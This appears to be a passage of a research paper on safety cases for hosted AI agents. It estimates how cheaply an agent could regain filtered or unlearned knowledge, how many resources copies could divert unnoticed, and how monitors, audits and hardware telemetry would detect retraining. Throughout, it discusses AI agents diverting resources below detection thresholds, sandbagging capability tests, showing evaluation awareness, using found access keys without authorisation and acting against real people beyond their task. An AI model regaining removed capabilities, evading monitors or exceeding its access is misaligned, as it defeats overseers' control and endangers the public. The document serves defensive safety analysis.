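Outsiders can't download and retrain a hosted model, but if the model works as an agent, it may regain the missing knowledge itself. The developer then has to claim that the agent, together with all its copies, couldn't do so with the resources it could divert before anyone noticed. In symbols,

C > U,

where C is the reacquisition cost for the agent and U is the unnoticed budget.

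An agent might seek the knowledge on purpose, perhaps because training gave it goals its developer did not intend. It might also pick up the knowledge by accident during ordinary work. In that case it diverts no resources, so a limit on diverted resources can't stop it, and the developer needs a separate argument.

The claim is also weaker than a full inability argument, which Clymer and colleagues say must show that a system could not cause the harm even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. An agent with that much freedom could retrain an open-weight model. The cost of regaining the capability exceeds what the agent could spend unnoticed only while the provider limits what the agent can reach and spend, so the claim is partly a control argument.

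### What each route costs

Researchers have mostly priced retraining, but an agent has other ways to regain knowledge, and nearly all of them are cheaper.

| Route | What it requires | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a document during a task | Access to the document | Under 1 cent for a paper of 10,000 tokens |
| Saving notes in lasting memory | Memory that survives the task | Under 1 cent each time the agent rereads them |
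| Further training by the provider on the agent's own conversations | A provider that trains on them | About $3 for 1.5 million tokens, which the provider pays |
| Working it out from remaining knowledge | Time to reason | About 70 cents per million tokens |
| Asking another model | A connection to that model | Under 1 cent per answer, plus the seller's markup |
| Training a separate model | Chips, data and an open-weight model | $42 to $116 in the longest tests on models of about 7 billion parameters |

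The figures in every row but the last assume a model with 100 billion parameters and the same chip, speed and hourly price as before. Reading or writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Chips work less efficiently when a model writes than when it reads. Long reasoning may therefore cost several times more than the table shows, but it would still be cheap.

### Reading the missing material

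O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous biology information provided in the prompt. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the removed subject and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Every model answered each question twice, with and without the abstract in the prompt.

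The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they were given it. O'Brien and colleagues compare giving a model the abstract to giving it a search tool that always returns only the right document. They suggest that a small gap may remain because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

The cost of retraining is therefore a poor guide to how easily an agent with web search could regain the capability. After ten thousand steps of retraining, which cost $42, it was still disputed whether the filtered models had caught up, whereas a single abstract nearly closed the gap on the question it answered. Retraining has to put a whole subject into the weights, while an agent can look up what it needs for its next step and leave the rest for later.

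The test was easy, though, because each answer was in a short passage that the model already had. In a real project, an agent would have to find the right papers, combine dozens of them and notice when the papers left something out. A model with no background in a subject may be bad at that, and this experiment doesn't measure how bad.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it directly, so the model adds little to the danger. That is a reasonable answer to worries about human misuse, but it doesn't address an agent acting on its own, where the danger is that the agent itself has the knowledge.

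More direct evidence comes from agents that did their own searching. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to small models and then gave them tools such as web search and database lookup. The unlearned material was harmless and consisted of facts about public figures and the contents of books. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's response.

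| Subject | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

On public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. Unlearning lowered the score by 13 points when neither model had tools, but by only 6, from 74.6, when both did. Chen and colleagues tried three other unlearning methods on the same facts, and tools raised the score by at least 15 points each time.

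They then trained the agents in simulated environments, deducting points for searching for the forgotten facts and more for revealing them. This lowered the score on public figures from 68.6 to 47.5, still slightly above the 44.6 the unlearned model scored without tools. It also lowered the agent's score on related facts it was supposed to keep by about 5 points. More importantly for a safety case, an agent that has learned not to search could still search, so a developer who relies on this training is making a trustworthiness argument rather than an inability argument.

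Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, comes closer to an inability. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models could no longer answer the questions reliably, even with the abstract in the prompt. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated all of their defences. A hosted agent normally can't fine-tune itself, so filtering and circuit breaking together should be more robust there than in an open-weight model. The provider could still undo the circuit breaking by accident, since ordinary training on unrelated text quickly did so in the earlier experiments.

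### Memory and later training

An agent loses what it reads during a task when the task ends, unless it has lasting memory. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, describe how a fact in such a memory can spread from a conversation to its summary, then to a search index and a profile of the user. Deleting the conversation leaves the other copies in place. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds caches and backups to the places a developer has to check.

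Nobody seems to have measured well how much capability returns this way. Lin and colleagues tried, using three unlearning methods to make each of two 8-billion-parameter models forget invented authors, then giving the models a memory store. Scores on the forgotten authors rose in five of the six cases, once from 16.8 to 30.1. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore removed answers. But according to a caption in their paper, the memory store contained no record of the author to be forgotten. If so, the models can't have recovered the facts from it. The scores count words shared with the correct answer, so notes about other authors may have raised them by helping the models phrase their answers in the expected way.

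An agent can also accumulate knowledge without anyone intending it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that learns missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Each professor explains something harmless from their own field. No single conversation covers the removed subject, but together they might cover much of it.

Three hundred conversations of 5,000 tokens each come to 1.5 million tokens. An agent with lasting memory could store all of them for almost nothing and search them when needed. If the provider instead trained the next version of the model on its conversations, including these would add about $3 to the training cost. In either case, the agent wouldn't have diverted any money, because talking to the professors was its job. The capability would therefore return even if the agent could spend nothing unnoticed.

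To guard against this drift, the provider has to treat everything the agent learns as new training data, running the original filter over conversations before training on them and over memory at regular intervals. The filter may not be enough, because it screens for hazardous documents and each of these conversations is harmless on its own. The provider also needs to repeat the capability tests after every update, and often enough between updates to catch what builds up in memory.

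### Working it out, or asking another model

Barez and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it kept, without any outside source. In their example, a model that has lost one way of making a chemical might work out another. They don't estimate what this would cost.

The computing would probably be cheap. At 70 cents per million tokens, $80 buys more than 100 million tokens of reasoning, and a thousand copies could each try a different approach. But reasoning can't recover everything, such as the result of an experiment that surprised the people who ran it. This route is most dangerous where the removed knowledge follows from general principles, as much of programming and some of chemistry does, and least dangerous where the knowledge consists of measurements.

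Asking another model is simpler still. If an unfiltered model of similar ability is available, possibly from the same provider, the agent can send it a question and read the answer. Clymer and colleagues recommend analysing how the AI systems in a deployment interact, as well as examining each one alone. This matters here because a company that filters virology out of its customer-service agent achieves little if that agent can pass questions to an unfiltered research agent.

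*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to train a model they were given, and some downloaded a finished model instead. A safety case that counts only the cost of retraining would miss the cheaper option of downloading a model that already has the removed capability.

### How large is the unnoticed budget?

For an agent that does divert resources, a first estimate of the budget is

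U = n × d × t,

where n is the number of copies, d is the amount that each copy can divert per day without anyone noticing, and t is the number of days before someone does notice. Suppose 1,000 copies each divert one cent a day. Together they have $10 after one day and $80 after eight. They could pay for the longest attack on the filtered biology models on the fifth day, and for the most expensive retraining of the DNA model on the twelfth.

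The number of copies matters more than how much any one customer lets an agent spend. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described a deployment of millions of copies. If a million copies each diverted one cent a day, they would collect $60,000 in six days. That is what restoring a filtered model with 100 billion parameters might cost, on the higher of the two earlier estimates.

A provider that adds up spending across copies can lower U considerably. Suppose that a copy's normal spending varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $1, and that the copies vary independently. One missing cent is then invisible in the records of any single copy. Over all copies and days, the standard deviation of total spending is

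$1 × √(n × t).

For 1,000 copies over eight days, the standard deviation of the total is about $89, so a diversion of $80 is within the normal variation. For a million copies it is about $2,800, and diverting the same amount per copy would add a noticeable $80,000. If the provider investigates whenever the total is three standard deviations too high, the agents can divert roughly $270 in the small deployment and $8,500 in the large one. U then grows with the square root of the number of copies instead of in proportion to it.

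These numbers are invented, and real spending is messier. Spending doesn't vary independently across copies, because a busy Monday raises it for all of them at once. The provider also has to know what total to expect, and if the diversion began on the first day of deployment, the records that define normal spending already include it.

The formula also treats every resource as money, so it can overstate U. One cent buys about nine seconds on a rented chip. Nine seconds on each of 1,000 machines would add up to two and a half hours of training only if the copies controlled those machines. A hosted agent usually controls only the text it writes and the tools it calls. To pool what they divert, the copies would need a shared account or another common store, and a way to coordinate. Copies that can't communicate or pay for anything have a much smaller budget than n × d × t.

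### Can agents retrain models?

The price of chips matters only if current agents can retrain a model. Rank and colleagues tested this in early 2026 by giving each agent one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to train a small language model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, for a particular test. The agents got no starter code or training data and had to choose their own methods. The chip cost up to $30 per attempt.

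In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to write short programs. Its first full training run hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the training data by about 90%, tried again, fixed an unrelated software error and used the remaining time for one more round. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. The whole project cost about $33, including $4.62 for the agent's own usage.

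The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score across seven tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies that made the models reached 51.1% with their own versions, using far more computing. On narrower goals, the agents sometimes did better than the companies. One agent trained a model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where the official version scored 67%. Someone restoring a removed subject also has a narrow goal, so this result is probably more relevant than the average.

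On a test of graduate-level science, though, no agent averaged more than 28%, and guessing scores 25%. Calling functions mostly requires writing in the right format, which a model can learn from a few thousand examples. The agents were apparently better at teaching format than knowledge. An agent trying to restore a model's knowledge of virology would have to find the data before it could teach it.

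A developer shouldn't rely on that weakness for long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1%. The software around an agent can also improve its results. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training recipes and a second agent to diagnose its results. On three tests, it closed 75% of the gap between an untrained model and the official version, compared with 49% without them.

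Lim and colleagues also analysed 1,338 attempts from the benchmark to find out what limited the agents. About two-thirds of the attempts got as far as training a model. The agents were good at carrying out a plan and repairing errors, but they switched to a different method or type of data between training runs only 2.1% of the time. They switched more often on a hard mathematics test where final scores stayed close to zero, but no agent did so more than about 11% of the time. When a person told an agent to switch halfway through, the result improved by up to 17 points.

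This gives a safety case only limited support, because an agent that never reconsiders its first plan can still succeed if that plan is right. Most agents began with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the same method researchers used to restore removed knowledge in earlier experiments.

### Why access matters more than money

However much it spends, a hosted agent can't retrain itself unless it can access its own weights or a service that will fine-tune them. It can train a separate model, but then the knowledge ends up in that model, which may be much weaker, and the agent would have to query it. For anything the agent can find on the web, this would be slower and more expensive than searching.

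The budget therefore matters in fewer situations than the formula implies. If an agent has open web access and the removed knowledge is public, it can read what it needs for less than a cent, so no realistic spending limit will stop it. If it has no network connection, no lasting memory and no way to pay for anything, a larger budget wouldn't help it much beyond giving it more time to reason. The budget matters mainly between these extremes, for instance when the agent can rent computers but the data isn't freely available.

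Agents that do AI research for their own developer are the hardest case. Their work requires chips, training data and often the weights of unreleased models. A ten-hour training run on one chip would look like any other among many legitimate experiments. For these agents, the $30 that Rank and colleagues report is a better guide than one cent a day to how much spending might go unnoticed.

Limits on access can also fail. Some agents in that study found access keys to paid AI services and used them without authorisation to generate training data, apparently only to score well on the task. An estimate of what an agent could spend unnoticed therefore has to include any key, account or idle machine it could find, including other people's, as well as the money assigned to it.

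The same reliance on access gives the provider an option that the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed knowledge in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users. A vaccine researcher's agent could then read material that is closed to untrusted users' agents. This works only if those other agents can't find the same material on the open web and nothing from the database stays in memory shared between users.

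### What evidence would support the claim?

The provider first needs records of the resources its agents use, totaled across copies and customers. The records should cover computing, purchases, calls to other models and access keys, because an agent that can't use one resource may be able to use another. They also need to go back far enough to show what normal use looks like.

Testers should then try to get around the limits on network access and memory. They might place a harmless stand-in for the removed material on an approved website, in a customer's uploaded file and in a message from another agent, then check whether the agent can still use it a week later. If it can, the agent could regain the capability by reading, at almost no cost, and the cost of retraining is irrelevant.

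The relearning test itself has to run through the agent's own tools. Lin and colleagues offer a suitable definition, although their experiment fell short of it. They measure how recoverable the removed knowledge is by

R = the highest expected score over all conditions c and strategies a,

where a condition might be the model alone, the model with memory or the model with tools, and a strategy is any permitted way of prompting the agent and using its tools. The removal counts as successful only if R stays below a chosen threshold. Taking the highest score matters because an agent needs only one route that works. An average over conditions would let two blocked routes hide an open one.

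Their results also show that testers should confirm that the agent can actually reach the material in the conditions that are supposed to offer it, and should count failed searches and empty answers separately from wrong ones. With only the search tool, one of the two models in that study returned nothing for 24% to 58% of questions, so its low scores partly reflect malfunction, not forgetting. As in other relearning tests, a reference model that has not had the capability removed should attempt the same tasks with the same tools. If both models do equally well, the removal makes no difference in practice.

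Finally, testers should ask the agent to regain the capability, with a budget well above U. This costs much less than the equivalent test for a well-funded attacker. If U is $80, a hundredfold safety margin requires an $8,000 test budget, which any developer of a large model can easily afford. The agent should also get the best available supporting software, since that made a large difference in the training experiments. Human experts should attempt the same task with the same tools and budget, in case the agent deliberately underperforms.

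## Would monitoring detect an attempt to regain the capability?

Even if regaining the capability would be cheap, a provider can argue that retraining takes enough activity, for long enough, that the provider would notice and stop it before anyone could use the result. The longest attack on the filtered biology models cost only $42 but took about ten hours on a chip, which a provider might notice.

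Relying on monitoring moves the safety case from inability towards control. Removing the knowledge still helps, because regaining the capability then requires retraining, which the provider hopes to detect. But the provider's monitoring and response prevent the harm. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for every control argument, so the claim that monitoring would detect retraining no longer holds once someone steals the weights. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, even a perfect monitor leaves a 1% chance each year that someone can retrain the model unobserved.

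### Checking whether the model has relearned

In Clymer and colleagues' own version of the argument, the developer monitors for relearned facts rather than for retraining. It tests for them by fine-tuning the system on questions and answers related to the removed facts. If the facts have returned, the developer resets the system's memory or erases the facts again.

Clymer and colleagues don't specify the test in detail. One sensible design would compare the deployed system with a copy saved on the day of release. Testers would briefly retrain both in the same way, then give them the same held-out questions. If the deployed system does clearly better, it has learned something about the subject since release. The testers should use copies and delete them afterwards, because the retraining may restore part of the capability. They also need to include the agent's stored memory, which a test of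 the weights alone would miss.

Resetting the system to a saved version is safer than erasing the knowledge again. A reset discards everything the system has learned since that version was saved. Erasing the knowledge relies on unlearning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning had mostly hidden knowledge rather than removed it.

The interval between tests limits what the developer can claim. If the developer tests weekly, a system could have the capability for seven days before anyone found out. Repeated tests therefore work best for knowledge that builds up slowly, such as the pieces an agent collects over hundreds of conversations, and are little use against an agent that reads a document and acts on it the same afternoon.

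Clymer and colleagues rate the practicality of this approach as moderate to strong, because developers may first need better unlearning methods. They rate its maximum strength as moderate in their summary but as weak to moderate in their detailed discussion. On their scale, a moderate argument can make the risk acceptable when combined with others of similar strength, while a weak one must be combined with stronger arguments. Removing more capabilities wouldn't necessarily strengthen the argument, because removing a skill such as persuasion might damage the model's general reasoning.

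Monitoring gets a strong rating for maximum strength but a weak to moderate one for scalability, almost the opposite of the ratings for knowledge removal. The raters expect people to struggle to monitor systems whose work they can't easily evaluate. A claim that needs both knowledge removal and monitoring presumably gets the weaker of the two ratings on each scale. Detecting retraining may scale better than other monitoring, though, because people can see that a training job is running without understanding what the model writes.

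### Noticing in time

Physical security has a standard way to judge whether an alarm comes early enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), written for nuclear sites, divides protection into detection, delay and response. Detection starts when a sensor reacts and ends only when someone has checked the alarm and judged it genuine. Delaying an intruder helps the response only if the delay comes after the first detection. A fence that takes ten minutes to cut gives the guards no extra time if the only sensor is behind it.

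A detection is timely if the response takes less time than the intruder still needs to finish. Schwartau gives the computer-security version as

P > D + R,

where P is the time that the protection holds, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to respond. For retraining, P is the time needed to restore the capability, counted from the first activity the provider could see. Collecting data on a home computer doesn't count, because the provider can't see it.

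The cost of a retraining run is a poor guide to P. A run that needs 20 chip-hours, roughly what it took to restore the largest protein model, takes 20 hours on one chip. On 80 chips it takes 15 minutes, or slightly more in practice because dividing the work wastes some compute. Either way it costs about $80. Suppose the provider's alarm takes an hour to trigger, an employee needs an hour to check it, and stopping the job takes another hour. The provider would stop the slow run 17 hours before it finished, but the fast run would finish before the alarm triggered.

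If H is the number of chip-hours needed and N the number of chips, the run takes at least H ÷ N hours. The condition then becomes

H ÷ N > D + R.

With H = 20 and D + R = 3 hours, N has to be below 6.7, so the provider would have to limit each user to six chips and prevent anyone from combining several users' allowances. Limiting chips would not be enough for easier recoveries. Restoring biology to the small Wikipedia model after the strict filter cost 46 cents, or about seven minutes on a single chip.

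A provider can avoid racing to detect the attempt if it withholds the newly trained model until a review is complete. Clymer and colleagues distinguish monitoring that blocks an action before it happens from monitoring that lets the action go ahead and shuts the system down afterwards. When a customer uses a fine-tuning service, the provider runs the job and keeps the new weights, so it can block the model's use during the review. The review can then take an hour or a week, but it still has to find the problem. Withholding models is harder on a research cluster, where employees and agents use them straight after training, so the provider has to meet the timing condition there.

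### The chance of noticing

Suppose a provider has a 5% chance of noticing any one retraining job. If the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one of n jobs is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

That gives 64% for 20 jobs and 99.4% for 100. The IAEA uses the same formula for an intruder who passes several sensors, but counts only the sensors that would give the guards enough time to respond. If the capability returns with the 20th job, detecting any of the other 80 comes too late to prevent it.

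The chance of detection depends heavily on how many jobs someone needs to run. Henderson and colleagues' simulated attacker tried 50 combinations of settings, which would give the provider a 92% chance of noticing. A person who already knows the right settings needs only one job, which would give the provider a 5% chance. A removal method therefore makes detection more likely only if it forces people to run more jobs, or longer or larger jobs that are easier to see. Expensive data doesn't help if the person buys it somewhere the provider can't observe.

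Independence is also a strong assumption. One person's jobs tend to resemble each other, so a monitor that misses the first may miss the rest for the same reason. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor can't recognise any of a person's jobs, and that otherwise it flags each one with probability 10%. The average chance per job is still 5%.

| Number of jobs | Chance of noticing if jobs are independent | Chance of noticing with a shared blind spot |
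|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

With the blind spot, running more jobs never raises the chance of detection above 50%. A provider that had measured only the average rate couldn't tell which column applied.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports figures that may reflect such a blind spot. The paper simulates the power use of a datacentre whose operator tries to hide a large training run. Against the most effective hiding strategy tested, the detector missed up to 73% of five-minute windows, and up to 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day. Practically none would have escaped that long if the misses in the day's 288 windows were independent. The daily test allowed far fewer false alarms, which explains at least part of the difference, but a run that is hard to recognise in one window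 is probably also hard to recognise in the next.

### What the provider can watch

A provider that offers fine-tuning can examine each job's data and the resulting model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how well an AI auditor does this. The auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run its own tests. It examined eight models that attackers might produce and five harmless ones, 20 times each. It detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1% when it had all its tools, and 23.1% when it could only read the data. Ordinary content moderation of the data would have caught none of these attacks.

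The attacks in that study removed a model's safeguards, so the 56.2% doesn't measure how often the auditor would detect someone restoring missing knowledge. Someone restoring knowledge might be easier to detect, because the attackers' examples looked harmless one at a time, whereas restoring virology normally requires virology data, which the provider already has a filter to recognise. False alarms would probably be more common, though, since honest customers fine-tune models on biology too. The 1% false alarm rate is also imprecise, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, all of the same five harmless models.

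Retraining also leaves traces in the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. A classifier using these readings recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It did almost as well with only five seconds of readings. On the hardest workloads, some of them deliberately disguised, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recommends an external probe because an operator can falsify a chip's own readings. The probe separated training from other work on a single H200 chip with 97% accuracy.

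These readings can show that a chip is training a model, but not what the model is learning. They are most useful on machines that should only be answering users' questions, where any training is suspicious. On a research cluster, where training is normal, the provider would also need records of who started each job, which model it changed and what data it used.

A power meter for the whole building is much less useful for this purpose. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of large runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the detector was supposed to ignore the four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs that ran in the background whether or not the large run was present. Restoring a removed capability would usually be a smaller job like these.

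False alarms can delay detection as well as add to its cost. If a provider ran 10,000 ordinary jobs a day on machines reserved for answering users, a 3.06% rate would produce 306 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 102 hours, or a full day's work for 13 people. With fewer staff, alarms would wait in a queue, and that wait is part of D. So even if the classifier needs only five seconds of data, the whole system can take a day to detect anything. Rahman and Tajdari note that the provider can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more real training.

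Stored memory needs separate monitoring because an agent can save what it reads without running a training job. Regular scans with the original filter can cover this memory. Repeated capability tests are a check on all the other methods, since they test for the knowledge itself, however it returned.

### When the model suspects a test

Repeated tests can detect a regained capability only if the model does not hide it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately underperform, and the developer would then conclude that it had not relearned the capability.

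A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't necessarily change the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits also tested conduct, so they don't show that the model would hide facts it had relearned.

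Clymer and colleagues' version makes deliberate underperformance harder by fine-tuning the model before judging its knowledge. They warn, however, that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the fine-tuning. Job records and power readings don't depend on the model's cooperation, so a provider worried about deliberate underperformance should give them more weight than the test scores.

### Testing the monitors and the response

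None of these detection studies staged an attempt to restore removed knowledge, so a provider would have to measure its own detection rate. The provider could remove a harmless subject from a model and ask a red team to restore it, without telling the monitoring staff when. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red team has advantages over real attackers, such as private knowledge of the countermeasures and the chance to try repeatedly.

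Showing a high detection rate takes many staged attempts. If the provider detected all of 59 staged attempts, it could say with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 95%. This assumes the staged attempts are a fair sample of real ones. Testing 59 versions of the same job would reveal very little about whether the provider would detect a different job, which is the blind-spot problem again. The IAEA recommends testing a range of scenarios, partly because a system sometimes does worse in scenarios that looked easier.

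Attempts by employees need separate scenarios. The IAEA handbook lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: authorised access, authority over other people, and knowledge of how the protection works. It also recommends requiring two people in the most sensitive areas. A provider could similarly require a second person to approve any training job that uses the weights of a filtered model, and send alarms to someone who doesn't report to the person running the job.

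The rehearsal should continue until the staff have stopped the job, closed the account and deleted every copy of the retrained weights. The IAEA calculates a system's effectiveness as

P(effective) = P(interrupt) × P(neutralise),

where P(interrupt) is the chance of reaching the intruder in time and P(neutralise) is the chance that the response then succeeds. If a provider reaches 95% of jobs in time but fails to find every copy in a tenth of those cases, its overall effectiveness is 85.5%. The staff should rehearse at night and at weekends too, when D and R are likely to be longest.

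During a recent test of hacking ability at AISI, AI agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to having real-time monitoring in place before resuming them. Reading the logs afterwards can explain an incident, but it is too late to meet the timing condition when a retraining job finishes in minutes.

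Measured rates also go out of date when the provider introduces a new model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. The provider should therefore repeat the staged attempts with each new agent. A year without alarms can't replace these tests, because it might mean that nobody tried to restore the capability or that the monitors missed everyone who did.

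## How long does a claim about cost stay true?

The reacquisition cost goes out of date too. A developer measures C with the chips, training methods, datasets and AI agents available at the time, but an attacker may return to the same weights years later. Most changes in between make the attack cheaper, though not all do.

### What changes the cost

The computing part of C is the number of operations times the price per operation. That price depends on chip rents, which can rise. In mid-October 2026, H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Both are below the $4 that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. At $2.74, restoring their largest protein model would cost $32 to $54 instead of $47 to $79.

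Rents then rose in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Late that month, the newer B200 chip rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52 an hour, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200's peak speed is a little over twice the H100's, but its rent was about three and a half times the H100's October index price. If those prices are comparable, the H100 was cheaper for retraining a model.

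Better training methods reduce the number of operations. Estimates of training efficiency usually concern training a model from scratch, and relearning may improve at a different rate. So far the cost of relearning has dropped in jumps, as when rewriting BERT-Tiny's weights cut the updates needed from 280 to 25. Such a discovery lowers the cost of the cheapest known attack, but not C, which is the minimum over all possible attacks. A forecast has to track the known cost, because attackers can only use methods they know.

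A newly published dataset can remove most of the cost in a day. If an attacker would have had to spend tens of thousands of dollars collecting data, and a university publishes a suitable collection, everyone's data cost falls to almost nothing. The collection doesn't have to cover the whole removed subject. When Maiwald and colleagues left retroviruses, the family most affected by filtering, out of the retraining data, the model still recovered on other viruses at about the same cost as before.

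AI agents reduce the cost of skill, since someone who can't retrain a model may be able to tell an agent to do it. The agent's fee hardly matters, because it was less than $5 of the $33 project described earlier. The average price of paid AI use also fell by a further 39% between October and November 2026, although part of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. C drops when an agent becomes able to do the whole job, because the attacker no longer needs an expert.

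The cost of regaining a removed capability can stay the same but stop mattering once attackers can use a newer open model instead. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute for a withheld model after about 1.05 years on average. Commey also points out that a substitute might be good enough for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion, so a newer model weakens a filter's protection only for the tasks that model can do.

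### A formula for steady decline

If the cost falls at a constant rate, it follows

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h),

where C₀ is the cost when the developer writes the safety case, t is the time since then and h is the halving time. The cost reaches an attacker's budget B after

t = h × log₂(C₀ ÷ B).

Suppose that restoring a model costs $100,000 today and that the cost halves every eight months. The cost falls below $10,000 after 8 × log₂(10), or about 27, months. The table gives this time for other hypothetical values.

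| Cost today | Halves every 4 months | Halves every 8 months | Halves every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 13 | 27 | 53 |
| $1 million | 27 | 53 | 106 |

Making the attack ten times as expensive adds only 27 months, at the middle rate, to how long the claim stays true. At the rate Commey assumes, the chance that a sophisticated attacker would still lack a substitute after the first 27 months is about 12%.

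When several causes act together, their rates add:

1/h = 1/h₁ + 1/h₂.

If chip rents halve every 24 months and the computation needed halves every 12 months, the cost halves every 8 months. If rents instead double every 24 months, the cost halves only every 24 months and takes about 80 months to fall from $100,000 to $10,000. A developer who estimated the halving time h from a period of falling rents could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate it.

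The formula works best for computing. Suppose $20,000 of the hypothetical $100,000 is for computing and $80,000 is for data. If someone publishes the data in the first month, the total falls below $10,000 in month 8 instead of month 27. A safety case should forecast each part of the cost separately and assume that someone could publish the data at any time.

Nobody seems to have measured h for relearning. A developer could estimate it by attacking the same model every year with the best methods then known. If the cheapest successful attack costs $5,000 one year and $2,000 the next, the halving time is 12 ÷ log₂(2.5), or about nine months. The developer would need several years of measurements to tell a steady decline from a single drop.

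### How cryptographers retire keys

Cryptographers have long stated security as the cost of an attack. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. The key size is the length of that large number in binary digits (bits). An n-bit security level means that an attack takes about as much work as trying 2ⁿ possible keys. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key has a security level of 74 bits. Each halving of the attack's cost removes one bit of security, so under the decay formula a system loses one bit every h months.

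Standards bodies withdraw key sizes as they become too easy to attack. The US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

Costs can fall unevenly, as recent factoring records show. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) describes how a team factored an 829-bit number in February 2020 using about 2,700 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). That record stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number in September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number 16 days later. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips (GPUs) and ran it on idle machines. Anyone who had estimated a halving time from the public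 records in August 2026 would have concluded that the cost wasn't falling.

The 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, as Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports. The standard estimate for the best known method on ordinary computers lets us compare this with the 2020 record. The work to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

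By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 6.7 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, or roughly 18,000 core-years with the 2020 team's software and processors. Each of Weis's chips therefore did the work of about 600 of the 2020 team's cores. If the chips were H100s, renting them at $2.74 an hour would have cost about $720,000.

By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key should take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or 900 GPU-years, which 10,000 chips could do in about a month. Ivezic reports Weis as saying that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break such keys. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to further reduce the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

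### Where the comparison breaks down

People have been attacking RSA since 1977, and one formula describes the cost of the best known attack for every key size. Research on restoring filtered models is only a few years old and has no agreed formula even for how the cost changes with model size. Cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI, but no method for removing knowledge has survived anything comparable.

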